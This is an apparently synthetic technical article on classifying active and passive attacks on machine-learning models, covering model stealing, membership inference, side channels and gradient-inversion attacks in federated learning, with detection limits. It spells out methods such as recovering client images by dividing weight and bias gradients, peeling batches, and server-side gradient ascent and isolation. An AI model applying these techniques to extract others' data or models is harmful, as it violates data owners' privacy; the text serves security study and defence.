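# Active and passive attackers against machine-learning models, and side-channel attacks by timing and power analysis

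## Where the distinction comes from and what a model exposes

An active attack on a machine-learning model changes the inputs the model receives, the data it learns from, or the state of the hardware that runs it. A passive attack collects information without changing any of these. For example, a passive attacker might record the size and timing of the encrypted messages that carry a chatbot's replies, or measure the power a chip draws while it computes. Timing and power draw are examples of *side channels*, which are unintended sources of information about a computation.

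Security engineers were already distinguishing active from passive attacks in the 1960s, when the targets were telephone lines and shared mainframe computers. Many common claims about the two come from that setting, especially that passive attacks are hard to detect and that encryption protects against them. How far these claims apply to a machine-learning model depends on what a model is and where information leaks from it.

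### The parts of a machine-learning system

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, its *weights*. The *architecture* is the layout of the calculation: how many steps, of what kind, in what order. *Training* sets the weights. A training program runs the model on examples, measures with a single number, the *loss*, how wrong the outputs are, and then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The *gradient* supplies that direction. It is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. One training step has the form

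w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

where w stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the gradient of the loss L, and η for a small step size. Since the program computes the gradient from particular examples, the gradient carries information about those examples. This matters in *federated learning*, where several parties train one model together, each keeping its own data and sending only its updates to a central server.

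*Inference* is the use of the finished model on new inputs. Most users never have a copy of the weights. They send a *query* to a company's servers through an *API* (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another) and receive an output. A model that sorts images returns a label and often *confidence scores*, one for each possible label. These scores usually add up to 1, with cat at 0.92, fox at 0.05, and so on. Two pictures labeled "cat" can have different scores, so an API that returns the scores reveals more per query than one that returns only the label.

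A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbot services commonly *stream* the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them, so the timing and size of the network messages depend on the text being generated.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

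Security engineers divide a defender's goals into three categories. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people learn a piece of information, *integrity* means that nobody alters data or behaviour without authority, and *availability* means that legitimate users get the service when they need it. Each takes a slightly unfamiliar form when applied to a model.

The secrets include the weights and architecture, which are the developer's property; the training data, which may be other people's medical records; and what users type into a deployed model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups leaks of weights, architecture and training data under "privacy", where older taxonomies would say "confidentiality". It also warns that people who interact with a finished model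 may extract information about its training data even if cryptographic methods kept that data hidden throughout training, a risk with no real parallel for a stored file.

A file has integrity if its bits are the ones the owner saved. A model can meet that standard and still have its integrity violated. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and give the predictions the attacker wants. One of their examples is a vision system that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone has altered the image, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Tampering with the training data, or *poisoning*, does change the weights, but through the ordinary training procedure, with the training code intact.

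Poisoning can also damage availability if the attacker spoils so much of the data that the model becomes useless to everyone. Inputs that make a model use unusual amounts of time and energy can damage it too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these "energy-latency" attacks require only ordinary query access.

### Wiretaps, radiation and intruders

The early literature on computer security concerned time-sharing, in which many people at remote terminals used one computer over telephone lines. In *System Implications of Information Privacy*, Petersen and Turn (1967) assumed that nobody could physically secure these lines. They concluded that the only broadly effective countermeasure to wiretapping was secret codes, which they called privacy transformations. The radiation from a working processor, which a receiver could pick up from a distance, was a harder problem, and they listed shielding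 processors against such "tuning in" as unsolved.

Two years later, Hoffman's *Computers and Privacy* reprinted much of their work on threats and countermeasures, including a list that separates "deliberate, passive" threats from "deliberate, active" ones. The passive group contains only wiretapping and electromagnetic pickup. The active group is longer, and the countermeasures' ratings differ sharply between the two groups.

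| Threat | Group | Encryption | Audits and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping, electromagnetic pickup | Passive | Reduces susceptibility; the cost of breaking the code determines how much | No protection |
| Browsing through files | Active | Good protection | Identify failed attempts; may raise an alarm or show the loss afterwards |
| Masquerading as another user | Active | None if it depends on a password, otherwise sufficient | Identify failed attempts; may raise an alarm or show the loss afterwards |
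| "Between lines" entry, over the connection of a user who is idle | Active | Good, if the code changes faster than an intruder can break it | Later analysis may show a possible loss |
| Reading what another program left in memory | Active | None, unless the computer can process data in encoded form | Possible alarms, later analysis |

The table already shows half of the later rule. Encryption protects against a wiretap and logs do not, although logs do help against intruders. But encryption also gets good marks against several active threats, so the table separates the two kinds of threat less neatly than the later rule does. The last row shows a limit that still applies. Encryption protects data in transit or in storage, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt the data before it can compute with it.

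In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, used the same division and defined the boundary more explicitly. Passive subversion meant monitoring information inside the system or on its lines without trying to interfere. The examples were again the wiretap and the radiation from electronic circuits, which a listener can record without physical access to the system. Active infiltration meant trying to enter the system, even if only to obtain data. For example, if the access codes are all four-digit numbers, a user can pick any number, get into somebody's file, and interact with it to learn its contents. The task force classed this user as an active infiltrator, even though the file is unchanged afterwards. It also classed an agent inside the organisation who merely picks up whatever information comes along as active, which is hard to reconcile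 with any strict reading of the word.

### The duality of 1983

In *Encryption-based Protection Protocols for Interactive User-computer Communication* (1976), Stephen Kent gave disclosure and interference separate remedies. A cipher protected the contents of messages from disclosure, and protocols built around the cipher detected an intruder who modified or blocked the message stream. Victor Voydock and Kent generalized this pairing in their survey *Security Mechanisms in High-Level Network Protocols* (1983).

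Voydock and Kent define passive and active attacks first by result and then by conduct. By result, an attack is passive if it causes an unauthorised release of information, and active if it causes unauthorised modification of information or denial of service. By conduct, a passive intruder only observes the messages on a connection, while an active one interferes with them. On a wire, the two definitions cover the same attackers, because someone who just listens can only cause a release of information. Elsewhere the definitions differ. For example, a user who guesses a four-digit code causes a release of information, so the attack is passive by result, but the user does much more than observe.

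A defender can reliably detect active attacks but cannot prevent them, and can effectively prevent passive attacks but usually cannot detect them.

An example shows why this held for encrypted links. Two computers, A and B, share a secret key, and an intruder controls the cable between them. If the intruder copies bits off the cable, the originals still arrive, so neither computer can detect the copying. But the copy is ciphertext, which reveals nothing useful about the contents without the key. Encryption can't stop the intruder from cutting the cable, deleting a message or flipping some of its bits, but B can detect such interference. A numbers its messages and attaches to each a tag, a short code computed from the message and the key, which B recomputes on arrival. An intruder who alters a message without knowing the key has to guess the new tag. For a well-designed tag of t bits, a guess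 succeeds with probability of about 2^−t, which for 64 bits is one in 18 billion billion. B detects a deleted message by a gap in the numbering, and an old message that the intruder has sent again by its repeated number. B also sends regular test messages that A has to answer, so it can tell if the line has gone silent.

Prevention works because the intruder is a third party without the key, and detection works because B has an exact test for whether a message is genuine.

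Voydock and Kent did not treat as absolute either the claim that passive attacks can be prevented or the claim that they can't be detected. They counted as passive leakage what an observer can learn from the length and frequency of messages, which encrypting the contents does not hide. Streamed chatbot answers leak information in this way. Hiding these patterns means padding messages to a uniform length and sending dummy traffic, which uses more bandwidth than many operators would like. Voydock and Kent also acknowledge in a footnote that a defender can detect some wiretaps, which is physically plausible because a tap that draws signal from a cable slightly changes what reaches the other end.

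### A definition by system resources

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) changed the test from an attack's effect on the message to its effect on the system. The glossary, usually cited as RFC 4949, appears in the Internet Engineering Task Force's document series, but its definitions are Shirey's own and not an official position of the task force. Under Shirey's definition, an attack is active if it tries to change the system's resources or interfere with how they work. It is passive if it aims to obtain or exploit information from the system but "does not affect system resources".

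This definition is easier to apply to a computer or a model than one about messages on a wire, but it leaves a gap. Shirey presents the distinction as one of the attacker's intent, yet his definition of a passive attack depends on what the attack does. An intruder who wants only information, but whose requests take up processor time and memory, does not fit clearly into either category. On a strict reading, almost any request affects the operation of the machine that handles it, so only people who send nothing are passive.

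Shirey also points out that a passive attack can supply data for an "off-line" attack, in which the attacker analyses the data on a separate machine, possibly to prepare a second attack on the original target. In the time-sharing literature, Hoffman observed that wiretaps and electromagnetic pickup can compromise a password, and whoever has the password can then log in as its owner. A passive attack can therefore lead to damage beyond the loss of secrets.

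### From links to models

The duality carries over to one part of a machine-learning system, the connection between a user and a hosted model. That connection is an encrypted link like any other, so the reasoning of 1983 applies to someone who taps it, including the reasoning about leaks of length and timing.

Encryption cannot keep a model's answers from someone with an API account, because that person is their intended recipient. Hoffman reports a login scheme, Les Earnest's idea, in which the computer sends the user a random number x, and the user applies a secret mental rule T and returns T(x). A wiretapper sees both numbers but never the rule. Hoffman thought that even simple rules would be almost impossible to work out, but someone with enough pairs can fit a rule to them, just as machine learning fits functions to pairs of inputs and outputs. An account holder can treat the model as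 the unknown rule and collect thousands of such pairs, using inputs of their own choosing. Authors disagree about whether this *querying attacker*, who sends ordinary-looking requests and learns from the answers or their timing, is passive or active.

Detection also looks less reliable than the duality implies. A *manipulating attacker* changes inputs, training data, protocol messages or hardware state so that the system behaves differently, and is active on every definition above. But B's exact test has no counterpart for photographs or paragraphs. The doctored picture of a stop sign is a valid image, and it can arrive over a connection on which every tag checks out. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers work with, and that developers have adopted many defences because they appear to work in practice.

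The remaining attacker is the *passive observer*, who sends the target nothing and only records what it gives off. Encryption was meant to stop this observer, and it mostly does for data in transit. But the chip that runs a model ordinarily works on decrypted weights and inputs, and it draws power and emits radiation as it does so. Petersen and Turn listed this problem as unsolved in 1967.

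## What "active" and "passive" mean when the target is a model

Two papers from the summer of 2025 classify the same attacks in opposite ways. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of technology for protecting privacy in AI, puts *membership inference* (deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data) and model stealing under "privacy active attacks". Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, calls both passive. In these attacks, the attacker typically sends requests to a finished model and studies the answers, and whether that counts as active depends on the definition.

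Depending on the author, an attack is active if the attacker breaks an agreed protocol, influences training, intends to disrupt the system, or affects it at all.

### Four definitions

The protocol definition comes from secure computation, a branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. For example, three hospitals might want to know their total number of patients with a rare disease while each keeps its own count secret. Every party has instructions about which messages to send and when. An *honest-but-curious* party follows the instructions exactly but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, while a *malicious* party can do anything. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023), a guide in the UK's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), describes passive and active attacks on models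 as "roughly mirroring" this pair. In the guide, a passive attacker observes the updates and draws inferences from them without changing the training procedure, while an active attacker "actively changes the way they operate".

Defining a passive attacker as one that follows the protocol works well for federated learning, which has a set procedure. A hospital that takes part in joint training is passive if it sends the updates the procedure calls for, even though a passive wiretapper sends nothing. The definition is harder to apply to a hosted chatbot, because the API fixes the format of a request but leaves the content to the user. The terms of service may forbid customers to use the answers to build a competing model, but it is unclear whether a contract is part of the protocol.

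*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks by whether they alter training. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which learns to sort network events into normal ones and intrusions. A *causative* attack alters training by influencing the training data, for example by teaching the system to let a particular intrusion through. An *exploratory* attack does not alter training but uses other techniques, "such as probing the learner or offline analysis", to discover information.

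"Exploratory" covers more than "passive". Barreno and colleagues include the search for intrusions that the system fails to recognise, and whoever finds one will presumably use it. Later papers moved the term further from "passive". *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) counts an attack as exploratory if it affects only the data that a finished classifier receives, so a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" is carrying one out. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) defines exploratory attacks by their purpose of evading detection. Appel then equates "exploratory" with "passive" and moves evasion to the opposite category, "exploitative".

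This shift makes older claims easy to misread. Sethi and Kantardzic write that exploratory attacks, in which someone probes a classifier and then evades it, are harder to detect and prevent because the attackers use the same channel as ordinary users. Their remark isn't evidence about eavesdroppers, who don't use that channel.

An attack can also take place during training without influencing it, as when someone reads the gradients that hospitals send to a central server. This attack is exploratory under the 2006 definition. Biggio and colleagues define causative attacks as those that aim to undermine learning and exploratory attacks as those that target the classification phase, so under their definitions it is neither.

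Appel distinguishes passive from active attackers by their intention. A passive attacker wants to extract information from the data or the model and does not intend to disrupt anything. An active attacker intends to cause disruption by manipulating training data, inputs or something else. Appel classifies model stealing and inference attacks as passive, and poisoning, evasion and "sponge" attacks (also called energy-latency attacks) as active.

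Intention is a difficult criterion to apply because a defender cannot observe it, and the same requests can serve two intentions. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers can help one another, gives an example. One attacker sends a model many slightly altered inputs, looking for one that it misclassifies, and usually throws away the model's other answers. A second attacker, who wants to copy the model, could buy and use those answers. By Appel's test, the first attacker is active and the second is passive, although they use the same queries.

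Under the last definition, Shirey's, an attack is passive only if it does not affect the system's resources. Oualha similarly defines active attacks as ones that alter the system's operation, for which the attacker has to manipulate the model's parameters, its communications or other system properties. But Oualha describes model stealing as querying the model and observing its responses, which manipulates none of these, so the label "active" fits only if using the service counts as altering it.

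### What NIST uses instead

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues does not classify attacks as active or passive. Its five dimensions are the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. For predictive models, such as image classifiers, it lists six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
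- control of the inputs at test time
- control of the source code
- query access
- a "label limit", which records whether the attacker can also choose the labels of poisoned examples

This is more precise than a two-way split, and it shows why the querying attacker is hard to place. With query access alone, an attacker can threaten all three of a defender's goals by searching for inputs that fool the model, slowing the service down, or extracting private information. Attacks that slow the service are fairly new to the literature. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2014 that exploratory attacks on availability were possible in some applications but not considered of interest. Research has since addressed them in the form of energy-latency attacks.

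The list of six capabilities omits the ability to record network traffic or measure a chip's power use. Side channels appear later, as one of three techniques for model extraction. The taxonomy classifies attackers by what they control, so it has no obvious place for an attacker who only observes.

### Six hard cases

None of these sources covers all six cases in the table, so most of the verdicts come from applying the wording of each definition. In the training column, "exploratory" is the closest term to "passive", and "causative" is the closest to "active".

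| Attacker | Breaks the protocol? | Influences training? | Intends disruption? | Affects the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to encrypted traffic | Passive | Exploratory | Passive | Passive |
| Sends ordinary queries | Passive | Exploratory, unless the provider trains on them | Passive | Active on a strict reading |
| Chooses queries to copy a model | Passive, unless the terms of service count | Exploratory, unless the provider trains on them | Passive | Active on a strict reading |
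| Times a cache shared with other users | Passive | Exploratory, unless the provider trains on the queries | Passive | Active |
| Alters a test image | Active, if an honest input is part of the protocol | Exploratory | Active | Active |
| Poisons data to make the model leak it | Active | Causative | Passive by motive, active by method | Active |

The definitions agree only about the eavesdropper, and two of them agree more or less by default. An eavesdropper is not a party to any protocol and so cannot break one. Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for attacks on a learning system, so an eavesdropper who just wants to know what somebody typed into a chatbot is strictly outside their scheme.

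The disagreement about the three kinds of user is mostly over whether a query affects the system. Every query does, on a strict reading of Shirey's definition. But Shirey also defines an attack as an intentional attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. An ordinary customer does neither, so is neither an active nor a passive attacker. Somebody who copies a model against the provider's rules may well be an attacker, even if each of their queries looks like a customer's.

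The shared cache is a clearer case. Language-model services keep a *key-value cache*, a store of intermediate results that lets the model skip recomputing text it has already processed. If another user recently sent a prompt with the same opening, the reply can start sooner, and an attacker can measure the difference. But the attacker's requests also add entries to the cache and can push older ones out, which changes how quickly the service answers other people. The attack therefore affects a system resource, even on a lenient reading. It is still passive under the protocol and intention definitions, because the attacker sends only valid requests and wants only information.

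An attack can be causative by accident, which complicates the training column. Barreno and colleagues discuss *online learners*, which keep training on the data they receive. If a provider trains its next model on customers' queries, someone who sends thousands of queries to copy the current model also influences the next one, perhaps without knowing or caring.

The definitions differ most sharply on the altered test image. It makes the system fail, which most people would call an active attack, but it leaves training and weights alone, so Barreno and Biggio class it as exploratory. Under the protocol definition, the answer depends on whether the attacker is taking part in a protocol. In secure computation, a party that swaps its true input for another has deviated, although no protocol can prevent this, since nobody else knows the true input. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has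 no protocol to break, because they never agreed to one with the car.

Attacks that poison training data to leak information are hard to classify by the attacker's intention. Biggio and colleagues describe one such attack, which they call a causative privacy attack, on a system that detects malicious PDF files. The attacker first adds malicious PDFs to the training data, all with features that identify one author. Later the attacker submits other PDFs with those features and sees whether the detector flags them. The results may reveal something about who wrote the other files in the training set. The attacker wants only to learn a secret but poisons data to do so, which makes the attack passive under Appel's description of passive attacks and active under Appel's list of active ones.

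Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers in which poisoning strengthens a later attack on the finished model. Poisoning can widen the gap between how the model behaves on records it was trained on and how it behaves on records it has never seen, and membership inference depends on that gap. It can also make the model treat demographic groups more differently, which helps an attacker infer a person's sensitive attributes. Model copying seems to be an exception. Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning would make a model harder to copy, because it adds rare cases that the copy fails to learn.

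### Known and chosen plaintexts

Cryptographers classify attackers on ciphers by what they can obtain. A *known-plaintext* attacker has some messages and their encrypted versions, but did not choose the messages. A *chosen-plaintext* attacker can pick messages and have them encrypted under the secret key. The distinction matters because a cipher can resist the weaker attacker and fail against the stronger one.

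A model fits the same notation. A cipher turns a message m into a ciphertext c using a secret key k, and a hosted model turns an input x into an output y using secret weights w:

c = E_k(m)  and  y = f_w(x)

An account holder picks x and receives y, like a chosen-plaintext attacker. Someone who gets hold of a log of other people's conversations is like a known-plaintext attacker. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection sees only the encrypted forms of x and y.

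Choosing the inputs can make a large difference. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of a website that tells people from bots by how fast they move the mouse and how long they take to click. An attacker can try a range of click times and note which ones the site accepts. Suppose, to simplify, that the site looks only at click time and accepts anything slower than a secret threshold between 0 and 1 second. An attacker who can choose click times tries 0.5 seconds, then 0.25 if the site accepts or 0.75 if it refuses, and so on. Each query halves the interval that contains the threshold, so its length is 2^−n seconds after n queries, which is less than a thousandth of a second after ten.

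An attacker with only a log of other people's clicks knows that the threshold lies between the slowest rejected click and the fastest accepted one. If the log has n clicks spread randomly and evenly over the second, that gap is about 2/n seconds on average. Narrowing the gap to a thousandth of a second takes about 2,000 clicks instead of ten.

Barreno and colleagues make the same point about real classifiers, which have more complicated boundaries. An attacker who knows nothing about the kind of boundary may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows which learning algorithm the system uses may need only a few well-chosen ones.

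A modern cipher is designed to withstand chosen plaintexts by producing output that looks random to anyone without the key. A model cannot do this and remain useful, so the analogy with cryptography fails here. Customers pay for a model because its answers depend on their inputs in a regular way, and an attacker copies that regularity. Limiting the number of queries or the detail of the answers can slow the attacker down, but a correct answer always reveals something about f_w.

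Nor does the terminology separate an ordinary customer from someone copying the model. "Chosen-plaintext" describes an ability, and everyone with an account has it.

### Observers, querying attackers and manipulators

A workable division needs a category for attackers who query the model, since definitions differ most often on how to classify them. It must also classify attackers by what they do, which a defender may be able to observe, rather than by what they want.

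Dividing attackers into three groups meets both conditions. Passive observers only record, querying attackers only send requests, and manipulating attackers change how the system behaves. In the table, the eavesdropper is a passive observer. The person copying a model and the person timing a cache are querying attackers, as is anyone who learns secrets from ordinary queries. The last two rows describe manipulating attackers, including the one who poisons data purely to learn a secret.

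An attacker who times a cache changes the state of the hardware, but only as every customer's request does. The model gives the same answers as before, so they belong with the attackers who query the model.

The categories apply to stages of an attack, and one person can go through several. The attacker who probes the click-time test is a querying attacker until they learn the threshold, then becomes a manipulating attacker once a bot starts faking human click times. Attacks that find a misleading image by trial and error combine querying and manipulating, because each query is a slightly altered image. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

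An honest-but-curious participant in joint training does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, so it is best to keep the separate name. The participant sends messages, so it is not a passive observer, but it sends only those the protocol requires. It makes no queries of its own and does not change how the system behaves.

Attackers in more than one category can also use side channels. An observer can record a chip's power draw, and a querying attacker can time replies. Vassilev and colleagues also list an attack based on Rowhammer among side-channel methods of model extraction. That attacker manipulates the hardware in order to read from it, rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of memory to disturb the cells in neighbouring rows.

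### Knowledge and insider status

An attacker who observes, queries or manipulates a model may know a lot about it or very little. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture, and *black-box* if the attacker has little or none. *Gray-box* attacks are in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An engineer who knows a model's architecture can passively record the machine's power use, while a stranger who knows almost nothing about the model can manipulate its input by finding a misleading image through trial and error.

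White-box knowledge and insider status often go together, but an attacker can have one without the other, so the link Appel draws between white-box knowledge and an "internal attacker" doesn't always hold. Outsiders can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a clerk who labels training images for the developer may never have seen the model's weights.

Shirey defines an insider as someone with authorised access to a system's resources who uses them in a way that the party granting the access did not approve. By this definition, a paying customer who copies a model in breach of the terms of service is an insider, despite having no more access than any other customer. Stating what access the attacker had is safer than relying on the word "insider".

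An attacker's knowledge can also change during an attack. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of the model and recovers its weights and architecture through queries can then mount white-box attacks, such as using the gradients to find small changes to an image that will mislead the original model.

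## When an attack can be detected, and the test case of joint training

How well a defender can detect an attack depends on how much the attack changes the records the defender keeps, such as request logs, network captures, or the messages participants exchange during training. *Detectability* is how much better than chance a defender can tell from given records whether an attack took place. It has an exact mathematical limit, which the labels "active" and "passive" indicate only roughly.

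### A limit on every detector

Suppose the records follow a probability distribution P when there is no attack and a distribution Q when there is one. A detector is a rule that raises an alarm for some set A of possible records. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, Q(A). Its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of attack-free cases that do, P(A). Then

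TPR − FPR = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The inequality holds because "the records fall in A" is one such event. A detector can reach the limit by raising the alarm for exactly those records that are more likely with an attack than without.

Suppose a provider records only whether each account sent more than 1,000 requests yesterday. If 2% of ordinary accounts and 60% of accounts copying the model did so, the distance is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. No detector using only this record can have a true-positive rate more than 58 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

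If the attack leaves the distribution of the records unchanged, the distance is zero and the two rates are equal. A detector can then catch 90% of attacks only by also raising the alarm in 90% of attack-free cases, which is no better than raising it at random. More computing power would not help. More observations help only if each one carries some trace of the attack, because the distance over n independent observations is at most n times the distance for one. A faint trace can become visible over hundreds of rounds.

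The limit always applies to a particular set of records. A wiretap, for example, leaves no trace in the server's logs but may show up on a meter attached to the cable. Deleting or summarising records can only reduce the distance, while keeping a new kind of record can increase it. An attack can therefore be called undetectable only with respect to a specified set of records.

### Why most alerts can be false

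A detector can come close to the ideal and still give mostly false alerts. A service might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and a detector that catches 95% of attackers and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. The gap between those two rates is 94.9 percentage points out of a possible 100. Yet the detector flags 95 attackers and about 1,000 ordinary customers, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

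Catching every attacker would barely change this, because only 100 of 1,100 alerts would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about half the alerts would then be true. If one of five hospitals were an attacker, the original detector would give an average of 0.95 true alerts and 0.004 false ones. An alarm is therefore much easier to act on in a small group of known participants than in a public service, at least if the detector runs only once.

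### One attacker, two modes

In federated learning, an attacker can pursue the same secret with or without breaking the rules, so researchers can measure how much breaking them helps and how easy it is to detect. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle of three phases. Each participant, or *client*, receives the shared model from a central server and trains it on local data. The client then sends back its update, and the server combines the updates into a new shared model. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving. The clients may be a few organisations with a lot of data each ("cross-silo") or many phones and other devices ("cross-device").

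In the simplest version, a client computes one gradient on a *batch* of its records and sends it to the server. In another common version, the client takes several training steps and sends the total change.

Papers on federated learning call a server passive if it is honest-but-curious and active if it changes the model before sending it out. An active server in this sense is a manipulating attacker.

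### Recovering data from gradients

*Gradient inversion* means reconstructing training data from the gradient that a client sends. One method works by trial and error, and *TIP* (2026) sets out its steps. The server makes up an input x′ and a label y′, runs them through its copy of the model, and computes the gradient ∇W′ they would have produced. It then adjusts x′ and y′ to reduce the distance to the client's real gradient ∇W, for example

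‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

If the match becomes very close, x′ may resemble the client's data.

Another method needs only division. A *neuron* in the first layer of a network multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b called the *bias*, and passes the sum z on if it is positive. If z is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the record has no effect on that neuron's gradient. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c. The server doesn't know c, but dividing one gradient by the other removes it:

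(c·x) / c = x

Suppose the input is three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and c is −0.3. The client sends −0.06, −0.21 and −0.15 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the last gives the exact brightness of each pixel.

With a batch of photographs, each neuron's gradient is a sum over all the photographs that activated it, so the division gives a mixture unless only one photograph activated the neuron. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends the trick by subtraction. If photograph A alone activated one neuron, the server recovers A, calculates what A contributed to every other neuron's gradient, and subtracts it. If only A and B activated another neuron, its gradient now contains only B's contribution, so the server can recover B and repeat the process. To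 calculate a contribution, the server needs the photograph's label, which it finds by trying every label and keeping the one that fits the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the recovered image was a mixture, and the server discards it.

An honest-but-curious server using this attack recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi compare this with an earlier attack that recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even though its server could tamper with the model. A server that also adjusted the biases, so that more neurons responded to only one or a few photographs, could recover over 90% of the examples in batches of several hundred on many datasets.

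The passive attack was tested in conditions that favour the attacker. The network had two layers and random starting weights, and the client sent the gradient of a single step. The method also requires every neuron in the first layer to receive the whole input, whereas many image models begin with neurons that each receive only a small patch. But the results weaken the usual assumption that a server has to tamper with the model to recover large batches.

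Text is harder to reconstruct than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by small amounts. The gradients of certain layers in a language model confine the possible inputs to a small subspace. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) searches for word representations in or near that subspace instead of matching the whole gradient. In tests on modern language models with an honest-but-curious server, its reconstructions scored over 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original, even after the clients had added a small amount of random noise to their gradients. An older attack recovered almost nothing from the noisy gradients.

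### Why the client cannot notice

A client's records consist of its own data, the models it received and the updates it sent. An honest-but-curious server sends the same models whether or not it later analyses the updates, so P and Q are identical and no client can use these records to detect the analysis better than by chance. An inspector with access to the server's machines might find the reconstructed photographs, which are not in the client's records.

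A common defence is *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, showed that a server can get around it by comparing rounds, because different clients usually take part in each round and the server knows which ones. Suppose each client contributes the same number every time. If A and B sum to 5, B and C to 7, and A and C to 6, then A is 2, B is 3 and C is 4. Real contributions change from round to round, so the attack estimates them by regression over many rounds. It uses only the few features of an update that indicate whether a particular record was in a client's data.

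Kerkouche and colleagues describe this attack as "completely passive and undetectable", which is correct for the records the clients hold. They also argue that active attacks are less practical, because clients can detect or prevent them and a company that gets caught loses its reputation. The strength of this argument depends on how much an attacker gains by tampering and how reliably the other participants notice.

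### What an attacker gains by tampering

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measured the gain for membership inference. Its passive attack relies on the fact that training pushes the gradient on the training records towards zero, while the gradient on a record the model has never seen tends to stay larger. The attacker computes the gradient on the record in question for several versions of the model and trains a second network to tell members from non-members.

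The active attack makes this difference bigger. For a target record x, the attacker moves the weights in the direction that *increases* the loss on x:

W ← W + γ · ∂Lˣ/∂W

where Lˣ is the loss on x and γ sets the size of the step. The plus sign reverses ordinary training, hence the name *gradient ascent*. The attacker then shares the altered weights. If another client has x in its training data, that client's next training steps sharply reduce the loss on x again. If nobody has it, nothing specifically corrects the damage. Repeating this in every round makes the answer clearer.

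A server can also *isolate* a client by withholding the other clients' updates from it. The client's model then learns from that client's data alone and retains more of it.

The experiments had four participants. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent.

| Data and model | Participant, passive | Participant, gradient ascent | Server, passive | Server, gradient ascent | Server, ascent and isolation |
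|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 photographs, AlexNet | 73.1 | 76.3 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR100 photographs, DenseNet | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| Texas hospital records | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Shopping histories | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 82.5 |

Gradient ascent alone added about three to five points, and a server that also isolated its target gained five to ten points in total. The attacker's position mattered at least as much. In every row, a server that only watched matched or beat a participant that tampered, because the server sees each client's update separately, while a participant sees only the combined model.

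These accuracies are for a well-informed attacker, whose inference network was trained on thousands of records already known to be members. They don't measure whether anyone would notice the attack. In isolation, for instance, one client receives a different model from the rest. The clients would find the mismatch at once if they compared checksums of their models over a channel the server did not control.

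### Clients that check the server

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client can detect tampering on its own. The earliest active attacks added layers to the model, which is easy to spot because the participants agree on the architecture beforehand. The paper therefore examines four later attacks that change only the weights and that previous work had described as stealthy.

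One of the four attacks sorts a client's records into bins. The server makes every neuron in a layer measure the same feature, such as brightness, but gives each successive neuron a slightly higher threshold. If one neuron fires above 0.4 and the next above 0.5, the difference between their gradients comes only from images with brightness between 0.4 and 0.5. If there is just one such image, dividing the difference in the weight gradients by the difference in the bias gradients recovers the layer's input for that image. Two of the other attacks use optimisation to find the altered weights. One of these lets the server describe the pictures it wants in words, such as "any weapons", and adjusts the model so that matching pictures dominate the gradient.

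The detector has three parts:

- The client inspects the weights. In a normal model the neurons differ from one another, but binning makes them near-copies, with biases in sorted or evenly spaced order.
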